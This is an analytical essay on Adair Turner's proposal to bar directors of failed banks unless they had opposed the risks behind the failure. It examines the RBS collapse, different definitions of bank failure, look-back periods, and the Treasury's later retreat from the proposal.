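# Barring executives of failed high-risk firms unless they warned of the risks

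## The proposal and the failure that prompted it

A post-failure bar keeps the people who ran a failed firm out of similar posts, temporarily or permanently. During the 2008 banking crisis, the British regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), could bar only people it could prove were unfit. In December 2010 its chairman, Adair Turner, suggested reversing the burden of proof. Senior people at a failed bank would be barred from similar jobs automatically, and could return only by showing that they had opposed the risks that caused the failure. Turner was responding to critics of the FSA, which had announced days earlier that it saw no grounds for enforcement action over the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), into which the government had put £45.5bn.

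### Two versions of the rule

Corporate Law and Governance's blog post *UK* (2010) contains a long extract from Turner's statement. He proposed the rule tentatively, saying it would "be possible" to set it. A director or senior executive of a failing bank could do such work again only after showing the regulator that he or she had "warned against and sought to reduce the risk-taking" behind the failure.

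A year later he proposed a stricter version in his foreword to the Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). The person would now have to show that he or she had been "active in identifying, arguing against and seeking to rectify the causes of failure", and the ban would extend from banks to all financial services.

| Part of the rule | December 2010 statement | December 2011 foreword |
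|---|---|---|
| Trigger (the event that brings the bar into play) | A bank is failing | A bank is failing |
| People covered | Board members and senior executives | Directors and senior executives |
| Presumption | Unfit until the person demonstrates otherwise | Unfit until the person demonstrates otherwise |
| Warning defence (the exemption) | Warned against the risk-taking and tried to reduce it | Identified the causes of failure, argued against them and tried to put them right |
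| Bar | Similar functions at a bank | Positions of responsibility anywhere in financial services |

The proposal works mainly through a rebuttable presumption, which shifts the burden of proof. Ordinarily the accuser has to produce convincing evidence or lose. Here the authority would start by presuming that the executive is unfit, and the executive would have to disprove it. Silence or little evidence on file would have protected an RBS director under the existing law, but either would have ended the director's banking career under Turner's rule.

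Turner seems to have described a looser test in conversation. According to the BBC's *Lord Turner wants new punishments for failed bank bosses* (2010), directors would face removal from the boardroom unless they could prove that they had argued against the bad deals or blown the whistle to the FSA. Under that test, one well-documented objection might be enough, whereas both written versions also require executives to have tried to do something about the risk. No version specifies how long the bar lasts, what counts as failure or how senior an executive has to be. These gaps are unsurprising because Turner was floating an idea for public debate.

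The proposal drew an objection almost at once. Future of Capitalism's *banning failure* (2010), a short comment on a Financial Times article in which Turner had made the same proposal, predicted that self-protective memos would multiply and asked readers to imagine running a bank amid them. It also pointed out that Turner had offered no matching rule for regulators and central bankers.

### How RBS failed

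RBS had grown by takeover, and its purchase of NatWest in 2000 had made it the second-largest banking group in Britain. On 7 October 2008 it could no longer fund itself in the markets and began to rely on emergency loans from the Bank of England. Six days later the government announced up to £20bn of new capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Three-quarters of that sum was meant to come from selling new shares to existing investors, but private buyers took 0.24% of the shares. The government later added £25.5bn. By December 2011 its whole stake was worth about £20bn, and Turner considered the loss small compared with the cost of the recession that followed the crisis.

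The Financial Services Authority (FSA) traced RBS's failure to several causes. The bank held little capital and depended heavily on short-term borrowing from other financial institutions. Investors doubted the quality of its assets, and it had lost large sums on credit trading. A general panic then hit the weakest banks hardest. The FSA also suspected underlying faults in management and culture. But RBS's 2007 takeover of a Dutch bank, ABN AMRO, drew most of the criticism.

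Barclays had been negotiating a merger with ABN AMRO when RBS assembled a rival bid with Santander and Fortis. The three banks won in October 2007, buying ABN AMRO for €71.1bn in what was then the world's largest bank takeover. RBS's share was €27.2bn, about 61% of its Tier 1 capital, the core of a bank's loss-absorbing funds. RBS financed the purchase mainly with debt, most of it short-term, so the deal weakened both its capital and its funding.

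A buyer normally inspects the target's books before committing, a process called due diligence. ABN AMRO's board had recommended the Barclays offer and gave RBS little to inspect. RBS sent a detailed request on 26 April 2007, and three days later it received what Turner's foreword describes as "two lever arch folders and a CD". Separate online files covered LaSalle, the American subsidiary that RBS wanted most. RBS staff could not properly assess the assets in ABN AMRO's structured credit portfolios, which held complex debt securities that later produced large losses. The directors met on 3 May, some by telephone and without the full set of slides. Executives told them that most of the teams checking ABN AMRO had found "no show stoppers". RBS did no substantive due diligence after that day. In July the Dutch Supreme Court cleared the sale of LaSalle to Bank of America, and the RBS board went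 ahead without it.

Johnny Cameron, who chaired the bank's Global Banking and Markets division, later told investigators that the due diligence had certainly not been sufficient. He blamed habit, saying that RBS had done no due diligence on its bid for NatWest, which was also hostile, and that almost all the surprises afterwards had been pleasant.

The board and the committee that acted for it discussed the ABN AMRO deal at a total of 19 meetings, and the minutes record unanimity at every stage. FSA investigators interviewed former directors and found no evidence that any non-executive had raised concerns about the deal. If Turner's rule had been in force in 2008, it is hard to see who would have qualified for the exemption. Each of these directors was on record as agreeing to the purchase, which the bank's next chairman, Sir Philip Hampton, called the key decision behind its difficulties.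 A director might have tried to show opposition to another cause of the failure, such as the aggressive expansion in structured credit, but the board had endorsed that too, in 2006.

### Why the FSA brought no case

The FSA opened its inquiries in March 2009. It looked at Cameron's conduct, the ABN AMRO purchase and the documents RBS had issued to investors. It hired the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers to gather most of the evidence. Its lawyers then had to judge whether a case against any individual had a reasonable chance of succeeding before a tribunal.

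To fine or censure an executive, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had to prove that the person had broken its principles of conduct or had knowingly taken part in a breach by the firm. Under the civil standard of proof, it needed to show only that its account was more likely than not. The test was still demanding because it required evidence of personal culpability: behaviour that was deliberate, or that fell below what was reasonable at the time, judged without hindsight. There was no strict liability, so the FSA could not punish Sir Fred Goodwin, the chief executive, for the collapse of his bank without proving that he was at fault. Errors of commercial judgement were not punishable in themselves either. The FSA would have had to show that the process behind a decision was clearly deficient or that the decision was outside the bounds of reason.

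The investigators agreed with critics that RBS's due diligence on ABN AMRO was insufficient in scope and depth for a deal of that size and risk, but they still saw no case to bring. No code or standard defined adequate due diligence in a takeover, and RBS's review was typical of contested bids. RBS had told investors in its offer document that the review was limited, and its lawyers had advised the board on whether it had given the deal proper consideration. The investigators also doubted that a fuller inspection would have changed the outcome, because ABN AMRO held many of the kinds of asset that RBS already owned and was not worried about.

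The FSA's own conduct made a case even harder, because a tribunal judging whether the bank's decisions were reasonable in all the circumstances would have considered what the regulator had known and tolerated. The FSA had known about the bid and had no formal duty to approve it. In August 2007 it had six people supervising RBS. Its reviewers found no breach of the minimum capital requirement of the day, but they estimated that under the stricter definitions agreed after the crisis, the bank's core capital ratio at the end of 2007 would have been about 2%, against a new minimum of 4.5%.

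Cameron was the exception. In May 2010 he agreed not to hold any post of significant influence over regulated business or take another full-time job in financial services, and in return the FSA did not pursue disciplinary action. The FSA made no finding against him, and he made no admissions.

The other former RBS executives could still be refused senior posts at regulated firms. Under British law's approval requirement, nobody could take certain senior posts at such a firm without the FSA's prior consent. Before consenting, the FSA applied a fit-and-proper test, which assessed whether the candidate was honest, competent and sound enough for the post. If someone already approved turned out to be unfit, the FSA could seek a prohibition order, which excludes a named person from particular roles or from the whole industry. When it closed the RBS investigation, the FSA announced that it would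 take the competence of RBS individuals into account in any future application.

Turner's proposal looks less radical given that the FSA could already decide, case by case, whether to hold a firm's failure against an applicant. His rule would have made refusal the default unless the applicant could prove they had opposed the risks. It would also have been easy to enforce, since a regulator that controls entry to a post only needs to withhold its consent.

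### Why Turner treated banks as a special case

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, and creditors normally cannot pursue directors for the company's unpaid debts. This protection encourages people to back risky ventures, and Turner did not object to that in most of the economy. City A.M.'s *FSA's Turner* reported him as saying that "in some other sectors we want bold risk-taking", even where it might end in bankruptcy.

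In his foreword, Turner uses ABN AMRO to explain why banks should be treated differently from other companies. If a manufacturer launched a contested bid on equally thin due diligence, the gamble might be reasonable, provided the board thought the possible gains justified it. If the bid went wrong, the shareholders would bear most of the loss and could dismiss the managers. A large bank that takes the same gamble can reduce the supply of credit, and taxpayers, borrowers and employees elsewhere are then harmed by a decision in which they had no say. Its shareholders therefore have too little reason to restrain its executives. Turner had also argued in 2010 that banks sometimes earn higher returns merely by borrowing more and running greater liquidity risks, so the public may get no useful innovation in exchange for the danger.

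This is also why he wanted a rule that did not require proof of misconduct. In the statement that Corporate Law and Governance printed, he accepted that the crisis had involved some incompetence, recklessness and fraud. But he thought the more general problem was that executives had struck a balance of risk and return that might have been acceptable in another industry. If he was right, better enforcement of the existing rules would have missed most of the behaviour he hoped to change.

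The argument is good, but it supports harsher personal consequences for executives in general and does not show that a ban is the best one. Because it depends on who bears the losses, it would also apply to any other industry whose failures mainly hurt outsiders. Turner, however, distinguished banks from some other industries. The BBC reported his view that the entrepreneurialism that leads to bankruptcy may be essential in high technology and retailing but is wholly inappropriate in a bank.

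### Legal sanctions or automatic consequences

The 2011 foreword set out two ways to make bank executives give more weight to the downside of their decisions. Parliament could strengthen legal sanctions by introducing strict liability for the results of poor decisions, so that a failure like that of RBS would more often lead to successful cases, with fines and bans. Alternatively, consequences could follow automatically from the failure, with no need to prove a case against anyone. The post-failure bar and the forfeiture of deferred pay were both automatic consequences of this kind.

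Turner said that strict liability raised difficult questions about the burden of proof and human rights, might be unjust in particular cases, and might deter able and honest people from working in banks. He thought automatic consequences would avoid expensive and contentious legal proceedings, but was not sure they would change personal incentives much. He also warned that if new rules went too far, "no sane person would ever consider sitting on ...", as quoted in The Independent's *FSA chairman Lord Turner sparks debate on tougher punishments for bailout bankers*.

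The division is less clear than Turner suggested. A fixed cut in deferred pay can be automatic because nobody has to assess anyone's behaviour, but a bar with a warning defence requires somebody to decide whether the executive's evidence of opposition is good enough. An executive whose career depends on that decision will contest it. Turner's worries about the burden of proof and injustice under strict liability apply at least as strongly to a rule that presumes a person unfit. The bar does save the regulator from having to build a case from nothing, which took well over a year in the RBS investigation and produced one negotiated exit.

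Ministers were cautious when the report reached the House of Commons. In the debate, recorded in Hansard as *Royal Bank of Scotland (FSA Report)* (2011), Mark Hoban, the Treasury minister responsible, promised to consider Turner's suggestion but warned that stronger legal powers would raise "some complex issues". Chris Leslie, for the Labour opposition, demanded strict liability for bank directors and threatened to table amendments. Matthew Hancock, a Conservative backbencher, wanted the ban on directors implemented. Hoban replied that the government should think carefully about debarring people who had been incompetent and had mismanaged their institutions. That was a different rule, because a regulator would have to establish incompetence. The Treasury did not publish its own version until 2012.

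## What counts as failure

HM Treasury's consultation paper *Sanctions for the directors of failed banks* (2012) set out the government's version of Turner's rule. It kept the rebuttable presumption but did not define a failed bank. The law firm HSF Kramer (2012) explained why this omission mattered. British law already required courts to disqualify unfit directors of insolvent companies, but its definition of insolvency did not cover a company that the state had bailed out. If the Treasury had used that definition, its rule would not have covered RBS.

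The trigger determines which firms' executives face the bar. It also sets the date for working out who was in charge, which is just as difficult.

### Candidate triggers

Insolvency is the most familiar definition of failure. A firm is insolvent when its debts exceed its assets or when it cannot pay them as they fall due. This trigger is easy to observe because a court order or the appointment of a liquidator usually marks the date. But governments seldom let a large bank go into liquidation, because it would then stop paying its depositors.

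Resolution is the legal process by which authorities take over a failing bank and sell, recapitalise or wind it down. In the EU, an authority must first find that the bank is "failing or likely to fail". The 2014 directive on bank recovery and resolution gave four grounds for this finding: the bank has breached the conditions of its licence badly enough to justify withdrawing it, its debts exceed its assets, it cannot pay its debts, or it needs extraordinary public support. The first three grounds also apply if the authority expects the problem in the near future. A reform package published in April 2026 amends the directive, and member states have until 11 May 2028 to adopt the core changes, according to the law firm De Brauw (2026).

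A bank can meet this test without entering resolution. An EU legal text on EUR-Lex describes banks that are wound up under national law because the EU's resolution authority saw no public interest in resolving them. Two Italian banks, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, entered liquidation this way in June 2017. Their directors would have escaped a bar that applied only once a bank entered resolution, rather than when it met the test.

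Public money is the trigger closest to Turner's argument about outsiders bearing the losses. But public support can mean a government buying shares or guaranteeing debts, a central bank lending, or a deposit insurance fund paying out money that it collected from other banks. Some support also goes to banks that are still solvent. The EU directive made an exception for some of these cases, and Italy used it in 2017 to put €5.4bn into Monte dei Paschi di Siena without a finding that the bank was failing.

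The other two candidates, licence withdrawal and forced sale, are weaker. Regulators can withdraw a licence for reasons unrelated to financial collapse, such as money laundering, and they may let a rescued bank keep its licence. A forced sale is hard to define because troubled banks often sell themselves under pressure from officials who never issue a formal order.

### The British definition

Parliament did define bank failure a year after the Treasury's paper, but for a crime and not for a bar. Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* created an offence of causing a financial institution to fail. It applies to senior managers of banks, building societies and the larger investment firms, and it has been in force since March 2016. A manager commits the offence by taking a decision, or by failing to take available steps to stop one, in these circumstances:

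- the manager knows that carrying out the decision may cause the institution, or another in its group, to fail;
- the manager's conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position;
- carrying out the decision does cause the failure.

The maximum penalty is seven years in prison, an unlimited fine or both, according to the official notes to the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*.

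Under section 37, an institution is failing if it meets any one of three conditions. The first is that it has entered insolvency, which includes liquidation, administration, receivership and formal arrangements with creditors. The second is that the authorities have used one of the "stabilisation options" in the Banking Act 2009, the British resolution tools, such as a transfer to a private buyer or temporary public ownership. The third is that the national compensation scheme for depositors and investors is treating the institution as unable, or likely to be unable, to pay the claims against it.

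This definition is workable for a post-failure bar because each event leaves an official record, so a court would rarely have to decide whether a bank had failed. But it would not have covered RBS in 2008. RBS never entered insolvency, the compensation scheme never had to treat it as unable to pay, and a government purchase of new shares is not a stabilisation option. The omission matters less today because the 2013 Act also gave the authorities a bail-in power, which lets them impose a bank's losses on its creditors. A bank in RBS's position would now probably go through bail-in and so meet the definition, but it might not meet it if ministers chose to buy shares again instead.

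Nobody appears to have been charged under section 36. In September 2024 a minister told the House of Lords that the Ministry of Justice's court database had recorded no prosecutions since the offence was introduced (*Financial Institutions*, 2024). The definition of failure is one obstacle, and proving what caused the failure is another. In March 2023 the Bank of England used its resolution powers to sell Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1. That sale was a stabilisation option, so the subsidiary had failed under section 37, but the trouble had started at the American parent, and a prosecutor would have struggled to find a decision in London that caused the failure. Black and Kershaw, in *Criminalising Bank managers*, questioned whether the offence would have a lasting deterrent effect and saw a risk in prosecutions that failed or were never brought.

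### The Australian definition

Section 206D of Australia's Corporations Act allows a court to disqualify people from managing companies after repeated failures. The Federal Court of Australia set out its terms in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Project Management (Aust) Pty Ltd* (2019). There are eight ways for a company to fail:

- a court orders its winding up because it is insolvent;
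- it enters voluntary liquidation and is unlikely to pay its creditors in full;
- it signs a deed of company arrangement, a rescue agreement with creditors, and is unlikely to pay them in full;
- it stops trading and is unlikely to pay its creditors in full;
- a creditor tries to enforce a judgment by seizing its property and does not recover the debt;
- a receiver or provisional liquidator takes charge of it;
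- it enters a court-supervised compromise with its creditors;
- a liquidator winding it up reports that it cannot pay its debts.

The list is wider than the British one for ordinary companies. An unpaid judgment or a business that quietly closes with debts outstanding is enough, whereas section 37 mostly requires a formal process. But bailouts are missing from this list too. Every item concerns creditors who have lost money or are trying to recover it, and a bank bailout is meant to ensure that creditors get paid.

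Australia offsets this breadth by requiring two failures within seven years. The Federal Court noted that the power therefore cannot be used against someone involved in a single insolvency. This should spare many people who were merely unlucky, but one collapse can meet the requirement if it brings down several linked companies. In the 2019 case, the two companies that counted against one defendant went into winding up on the same day. The requirement would be close to useless for banks, because the chief executive of a large failed bank seldom gets to run another, and by the time of a second failure the public would have paid for both.

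### Four banks under five triggers

Three large banks collapsed in the spring of 2023. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March, a day after depositors withdrew $42bn, and closed First Republic on 1 May. It handed both to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the federal agency that takes over failed banks. On 19 March, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse. The table compares the three with RBS and counts an American receivership as insolvency, by analogy with the British Act.

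| Trigger | RBS (2008) | Silicon Valley Bank (2023) | First Republic (2023) | Credit Suisse (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resolution | No | Yes, FDIC receivership | Yes, FDIC receivership | No |
| Public money | Yes, £45.5bn of capital | Only if deposit insurance counts | Only if deposit insurance counts | Yes, state guarantees |
| Loss of licence | No | Yes | Yes | No |
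| Forced sale | No | Yes, after closure | Yes, on closure | Yes, without closure |

If failure means insolvency, resolution or loss of licence, the rule covers the two American banks but not the two European ones. If it means receiving government support, the rule covers the two European banks, and also the American ones if payments from a deposit insurance fund count as support. If it means a forced sale, the rule covers every bank except RBS, the bank that prompted the proposal.

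Credit Suisse needed state support without formally failing. On 15 March the Swiss regulator and central bank declared that it met the capital and liquidity requirements for large banks. Four days later the government was backing emergency loans and had promised to cover up to SFr9bn of UBS's losses from buying the bank. UBS gave up that guarantee in August without using it. A rule triggered only by actual losses of public money would therefore not have covered Credit Suisse, although the state had taken on the risk.

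Ministers rescued RBS and arranged a buyer for Credit Suisse because they feared the consequences of letting such large banks collapse. A bar that depends on insolvency or resolution will therefore tend to spare the executives whose mistakes threatened the most people. A test met by either resolution or direct government support would cover all four banks, without requiring anyone to decide whether deposit insurance is public money.

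### The look-back period

A bank usually fails some time after the decisions that caused the failure. Suppose a chief executive fills a bank with risky assets and leaves in June 2028. In May 2030 the board brings in a new chief executive to save the bank, and it enters resolution a month later. If the bar applies to whoever is in office on that day, it falls on the new chief executive and not on the one who took the risks.

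HM Treasury described this outcome in 2012 when discussing a possible crime of being a director of a failed bank. It added that such a law could deter people from joining the boards of banks that needed rescuing. The Treasury rejected the crime partly for these reasons, but did not discuss the same difficulty with the presumption it favoured. The difficulty is smaller under the presumption, since nobody goes to prison and a rescuer can produce evidence. But a candidate might still refuse the job if a month's work could end their career.

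The usual remedy is a look-back period, which extends the rule to people who left within a set time before the failure. Australian law has one in section 206F, which the Federal Court of Australia (2010) quoted. The regulator can count a company against a former officer if its winding up came within 12 months of the officer's departure. Even this apparently simple limit was disputed in court when several people challenged notices from the regulator. One issue was whether the winding up had to be complete, and the liquidator's report filed, within the 12 months. The challenge failed, and the Federal Court of Australia (2017) dismissed an appeal.

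A period of twelve months would be too short for a bank. The Financial Services Authority concluded that the factors that made RBS's failure almost inevitable were in place by early autumn 2007, and the bank failed in October 2008. A director who had approved the bid for ABN AMRO and retired in September 2007 would have escaped the bar by a few weeks. In the invented example, the first chief executive escapes it unless the period is at least two years.

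Lengthening the period covers the executive who built up the risk, but it doesn't protect one who came in to rescue the firm. It also covers people with only a weak connection to the failure because, as the Treasury observed, a great many things can happen between a major decision and a collapse. Rescuers need a separate exemption, which could apply to anyone the regulator approved specifically to lead a recovery. The regulator could record that purpose when it approves them.

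Section 36 of the 2013 Act avoids the problem altogether because the offence depends on who took the decision. A manager who left years before the failure remains liable, and a rescuer is liable only for his or her own decisions. But a prosecutor must prove that a particular decision caused the failure, and Turner wanted an automatic rule to avoid that kind of proof.

The date of failure also causes a practical difficulty. HSF Kramer pointed out that a bank in resolution still needs some of its senior people to keep essential services running. If the presumption took effect immediately and applied to existing posts, the regulator arguably could not let them stay. Applying the rule only to new appointments would let the authorities keep whomever they needed until the bank was sold or closed.

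### How executives could avoid the trigger

The simplest way for executives to avoid a ban is to resign early. Senior managers often see trouble before anyone else does, and a fixed look-back period lets them work out how soon they have to leave. The bank then loses the people who understand its risks best. Most of the failures listed in section 206D count only against someone who was an officer when they happened. A receivership would not count against an Australian executive who resigned the day before the receiver was appointed, though a winding up within the next 12 months still could.

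Managers who stay can try to postpone the trigger. A test based on the balance sheet depends on valuations they help make. For example, they can lend more to a customer who cannot repay, so that an old loan does not yet look bad. Accounting rules can also delay the trigger without any manipulation. Silicon Valley Bank was allowed to record many of its bonds at roughly what it had paid for them, and by the end of 2022 the losses this left off its balance sheet were almost as large as its shareholders' equity. If the rule has a look-back period, each month of delay also puts more former executives out of reach.

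Formal triggers are harder to disguise, but executives can still influence which one applies:

- If resolution brings the bar, they have a reason to hold out for a private sale while the bank weakens.
- If a forced sale brings it, they may reject a good offer or sign early and call the deal voluntary.
- If loss of licence brings it, they can try to hand the licence back.
- If public money brings it, they may refuse capital that the bank badly needs.

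Bankers have worked to avoid state capital even when they faced no bar for taking it. In October 2008 Barclays raised money from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi instead. The British regulator later fined it £40m for failing to disclose arrangements with Qatari investors in its 2008 fundraising.

The most dangerous response to the bar is a last gamble to save the firm. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of failing if its managers do nothing, and its failure would cost the public £5bn. They could place a large bet that cuts the chance of failure to 70% but raises the cost of failure to £10bn. The bet raises the expected public loss from £4.5bn to £7bn, but it lowers the managers' chance of facing the bar by 20 percentage points. Managers who cared only about avoiding the bar would place it. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and limited liability already encourages it. A post-failure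 bar could make it worse because the penalty depends on whether the bank fails, not on how much it loses.

Authorities can reduce all these risks by acting before managers want them to. A forward-looking test like the EU's allows this, because officials can find that a bank is likely to fail while it is still paying its debts. But it also gives officials more discretion and the affected executives more to contest.

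### Broad and narrow triggers

A system-wide crisis makes every trigger less fair. When lenders panic, banks fail at levels of risk they would have survived a year earlier, so the bar applies to whoever is in office at the time. The Treasury acknowledged that a conscientious board can be the victim of "unfortunate decisions and outside events". It argued that RBS's directors were not responsible for the general crisis but bore some responsibility for the bank being in a worse position than others. This distinction is sensible, but it requires a comparison with other banks that no automatic trigger can provide.

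Turner's warning defence would not help unlucky executives much either, because those whose bank took modest risks and was caught in a panic may have had nothing to oppose. The Treasury's version would have helped them more, because they could have tried to show that they did not contribute to the failure.

A narrow trigger, such as insolvency or resolution, wrongly covers fewer firms, but it misses large banks that governments rescue by other means. A broad trigger based on public money covers those banks, but also some that did little wrong. In October 2008 the American government persuaded nine of the country's largest banks to accept capital together, including some that had not wanted it. The British government also had to assist its whole banking sector. A bar triggered by any public support would have put most of the industry's leaders under suspicion at once, and the regulator would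 have had to judge hundreds of claims for exemption during a crisis.

Unfairly barring an executive is easier to correct than missing one. An executive who is unfairly barred can ask for an exemption, but if the trigger misses someone, the regulator has to prove that person unfit, as the FSA had to with RBS. This favours a fairly broad trigger, provided an innocent person could realistically obtain an exemption.

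Taking public money might count as failure only if the bank could not have raised the money privately. RBS could not, while the stronger American banks had other sources of capital. This test seems better than excluding schemes open to every bank, because RBS received its first capital under such a scheme. However, it could wrongly count a sound bank as failed, because investors may refuse to finance even sound banks in the worst weeks of a panic.

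## Who is presumed unfit and who bears the burden of proof

A rule that bars individuals after a bank fails must specify whom it covers and what they must prove. In its 2012 paper, HM Treasury limited Turner's presumption to directors and changed what they would have to prove.

### The Treasury's proposal

Suppose that a healthy bank wants to hire the finance director of one that has failed. The application would go through four steps:

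1. The healthy bank asks the regulator to approve the appointment, as it must for any senior post.
2. The regulator sees that the candidate was a director of a failed bank and presumes that he or she is unsuitable.
3. The candidate has to prove that he or she neither was responsible for the failure nor contributed to it.
4. If the evidence is good enough, the regulator assesses the candidate in the ordinary way. If it isn't, the regulator refuses, and the candidate can appeal.

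The presumption has no effect until somebody applies for a post. This saves the regulator work, because it need not investigate a whole board when only one or two members want to return to banking. But a director who retires or finds work outside regulated finance never has to account for the failure.

The Treasury's test also differs from Turner's because it is based on whether the executive helped to cause the failure, rather than whether they opposed the risks. A director who sat silently through every meeting would fail Turner's test but might pass the Treasury's by arguing that silence contributed nothing. A director who objected to a takeover, lost the argument and then arranged the financing might get the opposite results.

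The drafting was imprecise in places. The proposal covered senior executive posts "in a bank", but the consultation question referred to posts in "other financial institutions", which could include insurers and fund managers.

### The two options it rejected

The Treasury considered a harsher rule and a milder one. The harsher rule would automatically make the director of a failed bank unsuitable for a senior executive post, with no chance to prove otherwise. The Treasury thought this would leave individuals without safeguards and might breach natural justice, the principle that people are entitled to a hearing before a decision goes against them. Parliament could add safeguards, but the Treasury expected them to remove much of the automatic rule's advantage.

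The milder option was new guidance stating that a past directorship at a failed bank would materially affect any application. The Treasury accepted that the guidance might discourage people from applying. But the guidance would not change the fit-and-proper test, and the regulator would still have to gather a body of evidence and show that refusal was reasonable.

Black and Kershaw (2013) doubted that the presumption would achieve more than guidance. In *Sanctions for Bank Directors*, they told a parliamentary inquiry that the presumption was "formally different but substantively neutral". They thought the leaders of failed banks were unlikely to work in banking again, with or without a ban, because their reputations were so badly damaged. They suggested the kind of guidance that the Treasury had rejected.

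Applicants already had to pass the fit-and-proper test, so the presumption would have mattered mainly on appeal. The regulator could have defended a refusal by pointing to the failure and the candidate's directorship, leaving the candidate to explain, rather than having to produce evidence about the candidate's part in the failure.

### The consultation

HM Treasury received 26 responses. Its *Summary of consultation responses to sanctions for the directors of failed banks* records that more of those who commented on the presumption opposed or doubted it than supported it, but gives no figures for either side.

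Many respondents thought the rule was inconsistent with the presumption of innocence or otherwise unfair. Some called it unnecessary, since senior appointments already needed the regulator's approval. Others feared it would make recruitment harder, especially at banks in trouble, and one respondent worried about building societies. Several supporters shared some of these concerns. But some people told the Treasury that the rule should go further, with either an automatic bar or a very high threshold for escaping the presumption.

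The most practical objection was that a director might lack the information needed to rebut the presumption. Directors who leave a failed bank lose access to its minutes, e-mails and risk reports, which pass to a liquidator or a new owner. The regulator can demand these records, but a former director may have only memory and a few personal notes. The Treasury's test made this worse, because directors must know what caused a failure to prove they did not contribute to it, and the cause may lie in a department they never ran.

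The Treasury's paper proposed no remedy. An obvious one would be a legal right to inspect the board papers and the applicant's own correspondence before the regulator decides. That would add cost and delay, but far less than investigating the whole board.

### Who should be covered

"Director" is a convenient legal category because every company has to register its directors, but it is a poor guide to who is responsible for a bank's risks. The head of a trading division may have more influence over losses than anyone on the board without being a director.

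Non-executive directors sit on the board but do not manage the bank. They depend on executives for most of what they know, so it can seem harsh to presume that they share the blame. Exempting them from the presumption would also be hard to justify, since their main duty is to challenge the executives, and at RBS none of them is known to have questioned the ABN AMRO deal. Read literally, the Treasury's wording required a former non-executive to prove his or her suitability for an executive post, but not for another non-executive seat, which such a person would be more likely to want.

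When regulators later designed new rules for senior posts in British banks, the only non-executives they covered were those with specific responsibilities, such as chairmen and the chairs of important board committees. HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) attributes this partly to the industry's concern that the rules would be disproportionate for other non-executives. The compromise is also reasonable for a bar imposed after a firm fails, but it would excuse an ordinary non-executive who voted for a ruinous takeover.

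The presumption of unfitness should cover chief risk officers only if they had the authority to block a decision or take it to the board. Because they are paid to find dangers, it seems natural to presume that those who presided over a collapse did the job badly. But the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) found that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit had lacked the status to challenge front-line staff effectively. Without this condition, the presumption could punish risk officers for failing to stop decisions they had no power to stop.

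The case for a presumption is weak below the senior ranks. Junior traders can cause large losses, but they do not decide how much risk a bank will accept. The government took this view in 2013, when it refused to reverse the burden of proof for anyone without senior management responsibilities.

According to the 2015 paper, about 340 banks and large investment firms had some 35,000 people in posts that needed a regulator's approval under the old system. The new system was expected to treat about 3,100 of them as senior managers, an average of nine per firm. A presumption limited to this group would be manageable even if several banks failed at once.

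### Written statements of responsibility

Choosing the right job titles still doesn't settle who was responsible for a particular failure. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, heard many senior bankers claim ignorance of what had gone wrong. Those who could not do so argued that everyone had taken part in the decision and no individual was to blame. The commission called this "the Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects take part in the murder.

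In 2012 the Treasury suggested two ways to make responsibility clearer. The regulator could specify the duties of each important post, or each bank could write its own statements of duties. Because banks organise themselves differently, the Treasury saw fewer difficulties in the second approach, provided the regulator reviewed the statements and made sure banks kept them up to date. Some respondents welcomed more clarity, but others warned of rigid job descriptions and a "tick-box" approach.

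Suppose a bank's statements name one executive as responsible for funding and another as responsible for lending to property developers. If the bank then collapses because it cannot renew its short-term borrowing, the regulator can start with the first executive, without an inquiry into whose job it was to secure funding. The second may bear no responsibility for the collapse. Without the statements, both might face the same presumption of unfitness as directors of a failed bank.

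Written records alone are not enough. Black and Kershaw pointed out that the rules already required firms to document the responsibilities of their approved staff, and struggled to see how the rules could be clearer. The Commission therefore recommended a more important change, under which a named person would stay responsible for an area even after delegating the work or leaving the decision to a committee. The Bank of England agreed in October 2013 that large organisations need to delegate, but that this must not dilute the responsibility of the most senior people.

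The law firm commentary in CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) predicted that individuals would find it difficult to deny responsibility, so cases would depend on whether they had taken reasonable steps. That question is much easier to put to a former executive than whether they contributed to a bank's collapse.

The statements are less useful for decisions that belong to the whole board. RBS's purchase of ABN AMRO, for example, cut across several executives' areas, and the whole board approved it. A post-failure bar would have to presume that everyone who voted for such a decision was responsible, whatever their statements contained.

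### The first retreat

The government asked the Commission to consider the presumption. The Commission rejected it in June 2013, calling it well intentioned but "a blunt instrument with several weaknesses". It thought the rule might deter people from joining a struggling bank and encourage the real decision-makers to avoid the title of director. It also thought the rule was too narrow, since it would probably not have applied to the bailouts of RBS and HBOS, or to the scandals over mis-sold insurance and the manipulation of the LIBOR interest rate.

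The first two criticisms are fair, but Parliament could have answered them by exempting rescuers and listing the posts covered, whether or not the holder was called a director. The complaint about RBS and HBOS is about the rule's trigger, which Parliament could have widened to include bailouts. A rule about failed banks would not have covered mis-selling and rate-rigging, because a bank can survive both.

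The Commission recommended reversing the burden of proof in different circumstances. The regulator would first have to win or settle an enforcement action against the bank, and then show that the individual had been assigned responsibilities directly relevant to that action. The individual could then face any civil sanction, including a ban, unless he or she could show that he or she had taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent the failing or limit its effects.

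HM Treasury's *The Government's response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* (July 2013) dropped the presumption about directors of failed banks. It gave the Commission's reasons, which were that the presumption could be a blunt instrument and that a reversed burden of proof would be more effective in making senior people accountable for breaches in their own areas. Parliament included a version of the reversed burden, known as the presumption of responsibility, in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. The government then replaced it with a duty of responsibility, which Parliament approved in 2016.

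| | Treasury proposal, 2012 | Commission's recommendation, 2013 | Presumption of responsibility, 2013 Act | Duty of responsibility, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The bank fails | The regulator wins or settles a case against the bank | The firm breaches a regulatory requirement | The firm breaches a regulatory requirement |
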